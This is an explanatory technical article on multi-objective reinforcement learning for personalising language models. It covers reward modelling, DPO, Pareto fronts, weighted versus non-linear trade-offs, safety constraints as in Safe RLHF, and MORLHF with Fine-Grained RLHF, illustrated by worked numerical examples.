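# Multi-objective reinforcement learning for personalised alignment: MORLHF, MODPO, Rewarded Soups and Personalized Soups

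## Background: from one average reward to several

Multi-objective reinforcement learning for personalised alignment is a group of methods for adapting a language model to people who want different things from it. Developers usually train a model on human judgements about which of two responses is better, and they pool everyone's judgements, so the model suits a kind of average judge. Multi-objective methods instead score qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness or brevity separately, then combine the scores, or the models trained on them, in proportions that suit a particular person. These methods all reuse techniques from ordinary preference training, and most of their mathematics follows from two of its formulas.

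### Training on comparisons

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which is called a *policy* and written $\pi(y \mid x)$. The model's *parameters* are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts.

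Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number for how good an outcome was. Nobody has a formula for how good an answer is, but people can usually tell which of two answers they prefer. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a human overseer compares pairs of short segments of an agent's behaviour, and the agent learns a reward from those choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the idea to text, with labellers picking the best of four responses. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It usually has three stages, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

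In the first stage, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The resulting supervised model also serves later as the *reference model*, which further training should stay close to. In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

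To turn comparisons into scores, researchers assume that a hidden reward $r$ lies behind the choices and that people choose noisily. The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. The *reward model* is a network, typically a copy of the supervised model with a new final layer, that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Training makes the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under the formula, by minimising

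$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the response that won the comparison and $y_l$ the one that lost. Only differences between rewards enter the loss. Adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes nothing, a property that becomes useful below.

The third stage trains the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model:

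$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and a policy trained only to maximise the score can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

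Text consists of discrete tokens, so ordinary gradient methods cannot backpropagate the reward through a response. The usual alternative is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples responses, scores them, and shifts probability towards those that scored well. PPO clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive for very large policy updates (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

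### The optimum, and a shortcut to it

The maximisation problem of the third stage has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the resulting probabilities sum to one. The smaller $\beta$ is, the more a given difference in reward shifts the probabilities. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, the reference model gives each 50%, and the first has a reward higher by 1, then the optimal policy gives the first response 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 88% with $\beta = 0.5$, and more than 99.99% with $\beta = 0.1$.

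Nobody can use the formula directly to write text, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by reading the formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model at all:

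$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This method, called direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model by classification on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new responses or using PPO. Each step raises the probability of the winning response relative to the losing one, with the largest effect on pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as PPO in experiments on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

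Repeatedly fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) presents low-rank adaptation, which instead freezes the original parameters and trains small extra matrices in each layer. On GPT-3 this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000, so research that needs a separate model for each objective often uses such adapters.

### What one reward does to disagreement

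Suppose a nurse and a student ask a chatbot the same medical questions. The nurse is on a ward round and always picks a two-sentence answer over a long one, while the student is revising for an exam and always picks the full explanation. Each answer therefore wins half the comparisons. The reward model's input includes the prompt and the answers but not who judged them, so the best fit gives both answers the same reward. By the closed-form optimum, the trained policy then keeps the reference model's mix of short and long answers, so training helps neither user.

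An uneven split is worse for the minority. If 70 of 100 labellers share the student's taste, the fitted reward gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a long answer by about 4,800. The 30% of labellers who share the nurse's taste then receive almost no short answers.

A single reward is therefore only loosely an "average". Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to people who disagree ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its average probability of beating the alternatives. This ignores how strongly anyone feels. Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Suppose,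 with invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes a response one unit less useful to each of 80 students and 20 units more useful to each of the other 20. The average student is better off by 3.2 units, but responses that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More data of the same kind would not fix this, because the researchers also proved that no deterministic method can always recover average usefulness from such comparisons alone.

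The same thing happens when labellers answer different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset in which half the comparisons record which response was more helpful and half which was more harmless. They then tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness half ranked the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so in 3.7%, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful responses. A model trained on both halves ranked the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. Combining the data thus produced a compromise between the two objectives that nobody had chosen, although the experiment tested only how reward models rank answers and did not train a chatbot with them.

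Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Most comparisons had only one labeller because of cost, so the data mostly do not show where labellers would have disagreed. The researchers wrote that when labellers disagree, "aligning to the average labeler preference may not be desirable", and suggested models that different groups could condition on their own preferences. Some of the disagreement is error, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a labeller may favour a longer response merely because it looks more helpful, and a comparison alone does not distinguish that mistake from a considered preference.

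Matching the average is also weak evidence that a model serves any particular person. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two equally large groups, one choosing option A 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still reproduces the overall 50%. Wu and Bodhwani also distinguish personalisation, which means suiting a response to one individual, from pluralism, which means representing the range of views in a population. The methods that follow aim mainly at personalisation.

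### Objectives, preference weights and the Pareto front

The nurse and the student would agree on which answer is shorter and which is more complete. They prefer different answers because they give these qualities different weight. Multi-objective methods make use of the agreement by collecting judgements on each quality separately.

An *objective* is one such quality, with its own reward $r_i$. *Preference weights* are non-negative numbers $w_1, \dots, w_n$, summing to one, that state how much a user cares about each objective. Together they give the *combined reward*:

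$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

This weighted sum is called linear scalarisation. Everything in the previous sections, including the KL penalty and the closed-form optimum, still applies with $r_w$ in place of $r$, which is a large part of why linear scalarisation is popular. Other methods exist, such as changing the weights during training or treating one objective as a constraint, but most also reduce the rewards to a single number, according to the survey of earlier work in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026).

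The table gives invented average scores, out of ten, for four models. The last three columns show the combined reward for the student, who weights completeness at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, for someone who weights both equally, and for the nurse, who weights completeness at 0.2 and brevity at 0.8.

| Model | Completeness | Brevity | Student (0.8, 0.2) | Even (0.5, 0.5) | Nurse (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
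| A | 9 | 2 | **7.6** | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6.0 | **7.8** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Each user has a different best model, but none should pick D, since B beats it on both objectives. One model *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of models that no other model dominates, here A, B and C. Any gain in brevity along the front comes with some loss of completeness.

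Nobody knows the true front for real language models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) observe in *Rewarded soups* that a better starting model, better data or a better algorithm could always push it outwards. Researchers therefore train or assemble models for a range of preference weights, plot their scores, and compare the resulting empirical fronts under the same training conditions.

When two fronts cross, a plot doesn't show which is better overall, but they can be compared by a single number, the *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area between the front and a chosen point that is worse than every model. The three models on the front cover $3 \times 9 + 4 \times 6 + 2 \times 2 = 55$ square units, measured from a score of zero on both objectives. Removing B reduces the area to 39, while removing D doesn't change it. A larger area is normally better, but Rame and colleagues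 measure the area between the front and an ideal point beyond it, so in their results a lower figure is better. Both measures depend on the chosen point. For example, model A would contribute nothing to the hypervolume if it were measured from a score of two on both objectives. The scores usually come from reward models, so a large hypervolume is not direct proof that users are satisfied.

### Users, objectives and the three places to combine them

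Most of these methods use the same set of objectives for every user and vary only the weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines a preference as a vector of weights over a fixed set of reward functions. A service with three objectives and a million users therefore needs three reward models, and each user is represented by three numbers. This scheme can't represent a wish that none of the shared objectives measures, such as a wish for answers in verse. Personalized Soups instead trains a model for each preference that a user can declare, but many users still share the same few models.

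*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its comparison of methods on this difference between the small number of objectives and the unlimited number of possible preferences. The work needed to serve a new user depends on where a method combines the objectives, and there are three places where it can do so.

One way to combine several objectives is through the reward. MORLHF (multi-objective reinforcement learning from human feedback) trains a policy on a weighted sum of the rewards. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduces MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization), which aims at the same optimum with a loss derived from DPO. Both methods fix the preference weights before training, so each new set of weights requires training another model.

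Methods can also combine objectives in the model's parameters. Rewarded Soups trains one model per objective and then averages the models' parameters, using coefficients that suit the user. Personalized Soups does the same with its models of declared preferences. A third option is to combine objectives in the next-token probabilities. Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding runs the single-objective models side by side and uses a weighted combination of their predictions to choose each token. With three objectives and preference weights in steps of a tenth, there are 66 possible sets of weights. Covering them all takes 66 training runs if the objectives are combined in the reward, and three if they are combined in the parameters or the probabilities.

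## What preference weights can and cannot express

A developer using a weighted sum describes the nurse with two numbers, 0.2 for completeness and 0.8 for brevity. This works only if a few nameable objectives cover what people want, if users mean the same thing by each objective, if one set of weights suits every prompt, and if trade-offs are linear. All four assumptions are simplifications. Linearity has the clearest mathematical consequences, because a user can reasonably prefer a response that would not score highest under any set of weights.

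### A few objectives, shared by everyone

People seem to judge single qualities more consistently than overall merit. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) compared two ways of collecting labels for a chatbot. Crowdworkers who ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, while those who gave one overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the labels approved at least 90% of the separate judgements, but fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

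Even with 69% agreement, people may still mean different things by "helpful". If two users disagree about which of two answers helps more, a shared helpfulness reward averages their opinions, just as a single reward does, and no weight on helpfulness can recover either opinion. Developers can divide the objective further until users disagree only about how important each part is. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, give an example from traffic control. The designers treat pollution as one objective until a map shows high levels around a school. They then split it into an objective for the whole area and another for sensitive places.

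Each additional objective requires another reward model to train and another weight to set. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) report in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that most research in the field handles two to four objectives, whereas a system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values would need ten. Ten weights that sum to 1, set in steps of a tenth, can be combined in 92,378 ways. Vamplew and colleagues cite one language-model system that balances 19 objectives, but few users would set 19 weights by hand. They also point to PRISM, a dataset whose participants rated responses on attributes such as factuality and creativity and stated how much each attribute mattered to them. Developers could use such data to give each user a personal scoring function, although all of PRISM's content is in English and its participants were online workers.

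### The same weights for every prompt

The nurse wants two sentences on a ward round but may want a full explanation when writing a care plan. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point about animals. Food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one, so the "exchange rate" between drives depends on the situation.

The closed-form optimum applies to each prompt separately, so a developer can replace the fixed weight $w_i$ with a weight $w_i(x)$ that depends on the prompt. The 19-objective system adjusts its balance to the context in this way. But users can then no longer state their preferences as a short list of numbers, so the system has to infer the weights, as it must when preferences change or users never declare them.

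### Linear trade-offs and the balanced answer

If trade-offs are linear, a point of brevity is always worth the same amount of completeness. With the student's weights of 0.8 for completeness and 0.2 for brevity, four extra points of brevity make up for one lost point of completeness, however long the answer already is. Linear trade-offs suit goods with a market price. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives the example of a mine that produces several minerals. The value of the output is the sum of each mineral's weight in kilos times its price per kilo, so the prices act as preference weights. Readers' preferences are less regular, because a reader may care a great deal about cutting an answer from ten pages to one but hardly at all about cutting it from two sentences to one.

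Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot a question, and it has three possible responses, each scored for completeness and brevity, in that order. Response A is a long treatise and scores (10, 0). Response B is a single word and scores (0, 10). Response C is a short paragraph and scores (4, 4). The pharmacist prefers C, because every answer needs to contain enough to act on and be short enough to read while a customer waits.

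With weight $w$ on completeness, the combined rewards are $10w$ for A, $10(1-w)$ for B and 4 for C. Either A or B always gets at least 5, so C never comes first. C comes last when $w$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that includes the equal weights someone who wants balance would naturally choose. Yet C is on the Pareto front of the three responses, because neither A nor B is at least as good as C on both objectives.

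In a version of the mining example with the same structure, one site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third yields some of both but less in total. The owner may prefer the mixed site because it partly satisfies clients with different interests, although no prices would make it the most valuable.

### Average outcomes and single outcomes

A chatbot that gives A or B with equal probability has an average score of (5, 5), which beats C on both objectives. A defender of weighted sums can therefore argue that the developer doesn't need C. But the pharmacist would then get a treatise half the time and a single word the other half, and never a balanced answer.

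The disagreement turns on when to apply the user's utility function $u$, which converts a set of scores $\mathbf{r}$ into a single measure of satisfaction:

$$\text{utility of the average outcome} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{r}]\big), \qquad \text{average utility of outcomes} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{r})\big]$$

Researchers call these scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns. The table takes the pharmacist's utility to be the lower of the two scores.

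| Policy | Average scores | Utility of the average outcome | Average utility of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | (4, 4) | 4 | **4** |
| A or B by coin toss | (5, 5) | **5** | 0 |

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, early days make up for late ones and only the average journey matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time. A user who reads one answer and acts on it is closer to the commuter who faces fines. When $u$ is a weighted sum, the utility of the average outcome always equals the average utility, so preference weights cannot express which of the two a user cares about.

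Weighted sums have a good mathematical justification for average scores. Suppose two policies have average scores $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$. A developer who uses the first policy for a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of prompts and the second for the rest obtains average scores of $p\mathbf{v} + (1-p)\mathbf{v}'$. Varying $p$ from 0 to 1 gives every point on the line segment between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{v}'$. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

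A convex set has no dents, so at any point on its front one can draw a straight line that touches the set without cutting through it. The slope of that line gives weights for which no other point has a higher weighted sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) states the general result that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may choose at random. *gTLO* (2022), by contrast, describes linear weights as incomplete because they miss policies in non-convex regions of the front. Such regions appear when a policy has to behave the same way every time. In the example, C lies in a dent between A and B, and mixing A and B fills that dent.

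Even for averages, the weights don't always determine a single mixture. At equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them all score 5. With a weight of 0.51 on completeness, the best policy is to give A every time.

This justification is enough for the operator of a large service who cares about mean scores over many conversations, but the pharmacist would get one of two unusable answers at random instead of C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* makes the same objection about medicine, where choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss may be inappropriate. The usual plots of average scores don't show this problem, because the coin toss looks better than C on them.

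### What the KL penalty changes

Because of the KL penalty, preference training doesn't simply pick the response with the highest reward. Suppose the reference model gives A, B and C a third of the probability each, with $\beta = 1$ and equal weights. The combined rewards are 5, 5 and 4, and the closed-form optimum gives

$$\pi^*(C) = \frac{e^4}{e^5 + e^5 + e^4} = \frac{1}{2e + 1} \approx 15.5\%$$

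A and B get 42.2% each. C keeps less than half of its original share after training, and any weights other than equal ones would reduce it further. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 reduces C's share to about 0.002%, while raising $\beta$ moves it back towards one third but never above.

The reference model matters more here than the weights. If it had given C 90% of the probability and A and B 5% each, the trained policy would still choose C about 77% of the time at $\beta = 1$. A user may therefore get balanced answers from a system trained on a weighted sum, but only because the reference model already tended to write them.

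### Non-linear alternatives

The simplest alternative to a weighted sum is a threshold. If the pharmacist requires at least 3 points on each objective, only C qualifies.

Lexical order ranks responses on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. With completeness first, it selects A. A thresholded version treats all responses that score at least 3 for completeness as tied. A and C both meet that threshold, so it selects C, which scores higher on brevity.

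The Chebyshev function (also spelled Tchebycheff) scores a response by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point $\mathbf{p}$:

$$u(\mathbf{r}) = -\max_i\; w_i\,|p_i - r_i|$$

With an ideal of (10, 10) and equal weights, A and B each score −5 and C scores −3, so C ranks first. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* adds a small penalty for the total shortfall, so that improving any objective always raises the score. Every Pareto-optimal policy is then the best one for some set of weights.

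These functions help the pharmacist only if the developer applies them to each response. If the developer applies them to averages, they again favour the coin toss, which passes the threshold on both objectives and has a Chebyshev score of −2.5. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how close some non-linear goals are to weighted sums. It maximises the lowest average score across the objectives by searching for the right weights. In the example, the search would end at equal weights and an average of 5 on each objective, which is the coin toss. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues wrote in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) that the field had largely overlooked users who care about single outcomes, and proposed comparing policies by their whole distribution of outcomes instead of their averages.

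*Scalar reward is not enough* makes the most direct case against a single reward. It replies to Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, who had argued that maximising one numerical reward is enough to produce intelligence, and that such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that no weighted combination favours a solution in a dent of the front, and that no single number can represent a lexical order. They also argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt quickly when its user's priorities change, and that separate scores help people see which trade-off went wrong. Silver and colleagues prefer a single reward because they regard multi-objective problems as special cases of it. Vamplew and colleagues regard the single reward as the special case, because it is a list of rewards with one entry.

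The practical arguments are reasons to keep separate reward models, which developers can do even if they later add up the scores. The mathematical argument is a stronger objection to weighted sums than to single rewards, because a developer who knows the pharmacist's utility function can calculate it for each response and use the result as an ordinary reward. If the reward is the lower of the two scores, A and B get 0 and C gets 4. With the same uniform reference model and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy then chooses C 96.5% of the time.

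Very uneven weights can also imitate a lexical order. If the smallest difference that matters on the first objective is 0.01 points, and the second objective ranges over 10 points, the first needs more than 1,000 times the weight of the second. An error of just 0.01 points in the first reward model would then outweigh any difference on the second objective.

Two technical difficulties remain. Since comparisons fix only differences between rewards, the zero point can shift from one prompt to the next. This doesn't affect how a weighted sum ranks responses, but a threshold of 3 points means nothing until someone decides what zero means. (The scale of each reward matters too, and affects weighted sums as well.)

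The other difficulty is that the non-linear utility of a total reward generally differs from the sum of the utilities at each step. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* gives an example with two steps that earn (0, 3) and (3, 0). Their total matches the ideal of (3, 3) and so has a Chebyshev score of 0, but scoring each step separately and adding the scores gives −3.03. Many reinforcement-learning algorithms rely on adding scores this way. The problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores one complete response, but it does when the aim is to balance objectives across a whole conversation.

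### Safety as a weight or a limit

In a weighted sum, enough of one quality can make up for any lack of another. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, an answer that gains 10 points of helpfulness and loses 20 of harmlessness still has a higher total reward. Requiring a minimum weight on harmlessness therefore doesn't limit how harmful an answer can be. A user who sets that weight to zero removes harmlessness from the reward altogether.

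Dai and colleagues instead treat harmlessness as a constraint. Their annotators label a response as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and separately rank responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels together train a cost model $C$. Rankings alone don't fix a zero point for the cost, so the labels set one by training $C$ to give unsafe responses a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero.

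The researchers would ideally maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible response, so they limit the average cost instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The number $d$ sets how strict the limit is. The algorithm enforces the limit by maximising $R - \lambda C$ while adjusting the multiplier $\lambda$. When the average cost is too high, $\lambda$ rises, which penalises harm more heavily, and when the policy is within the limit, $\lambda$ falls. The objective at any given moment is still a weighted sum, but training finds the weight that meets the limit the developer chose.

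Dai and colleagues applied the method to the language model Alpaca-7B in three rounds. On their own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges rated the final model more helpful than the original. They then compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The high and low weights improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still judged them worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final $\lambda$ has the same optimum, so the advantage probably comes from adjusting the weight during training rather than from expressing a preference that a weighted sum can't.

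A limit on average cost also has the weakness that the coin toss showed. If $d = 0$, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet the limit, even though the last is seriously harmful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and develops a version with a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes other work that constrains the whole distribution of costs or replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. Its own method applies the trade-off while the model generates text and leaves the model unchanged.

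One argument for letting users adjust harmlessness is that a toxicologist or a crime novelist may need answers that a cautious default would withhold. The argument for a fixed limit is that harm often falls on other people, while preference weights reflect only what the user cares about.

### Personalisation within bounds

Both arguments can be right about different kinds of content. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, propose dividing the decisions into three tiers:

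- **Tier One** contains restrictions that nobody may change, on material that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist content or threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce them.
- **Tier Two** contains restrictions and requirements that the model provider, or a company that builds an application on the model, may choose to add. A company might require its chatbot to present several viewpoints on contentious topics, for example.
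- **Tier Three** contains the user's own preferences.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. If the model provider rules out advice on making bombs, no user can personalise the model to give it. A user may still ask for a rude or sarcastic chatbot, since that creates little risk for anyone else.

Preference weights belong in Tier Three. Tier One needs a limit on each response, which is stricter than Safe RLHF's average limit. Tier Two could use weights or limits. For instance, a provider might let a verified toxicologist lower the weight on caution about poisons while keeping a fixed limit on instructions for harming others.

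In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) describe the personalisation open to a user as the overlap between what the technology can do, what the law permits and what the provider allows. They expect providers to set different limits. One might let users move a model towards the far left or far right, while another might permit only centrist positions.

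The 2023 proposal places illegal content in Tier One but doesn't otherwise settle which principles should decide whether a restriction is immutable or optional. Enforcement is also uncertain, because anyone with enough skill and computing power can personalise an openly released model without the upper tiers.

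## MORLHF: reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards

MORLHF is the most direct way to train a language model for a chosen set of preference weights. It follows the same stages as ordinary preference training, except that labellers judge each objective separately and the policy learns from a weighted sum of the resulting rewards. Most later methods are designed to achieve the same result with less computation, so researchers often use MORLHF as a baseline.

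### The pipeline

MORLHF, as Zhou and colleagues describe it, starts with a supervised fine-tuned model that writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts. Labellers judge the responses on every objective, either by comparing the two or by scoring each one separately. To serve both the nurse and the student, a developer would ask labellers which response is more complete and, separately, which is briefer. The judgements form one dataset per objective, and the developer trains a reward model on each.

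The developer then chooses preference weights, such as 0.2 for completeness and 0.8 for brevity, and trains a policy to maximise the combined reward minus the usual KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

PPO does this in a loop. The policy writes a response to a prompt, every reward model scores it, and the training program takes the weighted sum of the scores and subtracts the penalty. A second network, the *value model*, predicts how much reward to expect from the text so far. The *advantage* measures how much higher or lower the reward turned out to be than predicted. PPO makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

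For each new set of weights, the developer reuses the reward models but repeats the reinforcement learning, starting from the reference model. A user whose weights fall between two trained sets gets the model trained on the closer set.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

An early and influential example for language models comes from Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Personalisation was not their main aim. People find it hard to compare two long answers that have different faults, so the researchers asked workers to mark the faults instead. The task was to answer ambiguous factual questions from supplied passages, using the language model T5-large. Three reward models learned from the marked answers:

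- The relevance model checks each sub-sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, and gives +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it does.
- The factuality model gives +1 or −1 to each sentence, depending on whether the passages support it.
- The completeness model gives the whole answer a single score.

The policy receives each reward at the token where the relevant stretch of text ends. If reward model $k$ divides the answer into $L_k$ segments, and segment $j$ ends at token $T_j^k$, the reward at token $t$ is

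$$r_t = \sum_{k}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\; w_k\, R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ the text before it. The default weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness. These sum to 1.1, which is harmless, because multiplying every weight by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by it.

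The separate judgements were easier to learn. The completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly, compared with 57.2% for a model trained on overall preferences. Workers rated the policy trained on three rewards better than one trained on overall preferences in 30.5% of cases and worse in 24.5%, with ties in the rest.

To test customisation, the researchers changed only the relevance weight and trained a policy for each value. The table shows the percentages of sub-sentences and sentences in which the reward models detected no error.

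| Relevance weight | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 ("short") | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 ("medium") | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 ("long") | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 109.6 |

Changing one weight by 0.1 shifted every column, including length, which none of the three reward models measures. Wu and colleagues suggest that the relevance model penalises background information, so raising its weight produces short, direct answers that draw less on the passages and contain more factual errors. This pattern is an average, and it held in 24 of the 30 examples the researchers read.

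Removing a reward altogether had larger effects. Without the relevance model, the average output length on the development set rose from 102 to 179, because the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality model, the policy ignored the passages and made things up, and the share of sentences judged factual fell from 82.5% to 64.0%.

Relevance and completeness have equal weights in this experiment, but not necessarily equal influence. An answer with ten sub-sentences can receive anything from −10 to +10 for relevance, but only one score for completeness.

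### Why the scale of a reward matters

The preference weights multiply rewards whose scales nobody chose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that a labeller prefers one to the other. If 99% of labellers agree on which of two answers is briefer, the fitted gap is $\ln(0.99/0.01) \approx 4.6$. If only 60% agree on which is more complete, it is $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The brevity reward then has about eleven times the spread because brevity is easier to judge, not because anyone cares more about it.

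Suppose the completeness reward has a standard deviation of 1 across typical responses, the brevity reward has a standard deviation of 10, and the two are uncorrelated. The table shows the student's weights applied to these rewards.

| | Completeness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 1 | 10 |
| Weight × standard deviation | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Share of the combined reward's variance | 14% | 86% |

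An answer that is two standard deviations more complete than average gains 1.6 points, but one that is one standard deviation briefer gains 2. Training will therefore mostly shorten the student's answers, even though the student wanted completeness to count four times as much as brevity. To get that ratio in practice, the student would have to set the weights at about 0.976 for completeness and 0.024 for brevity.

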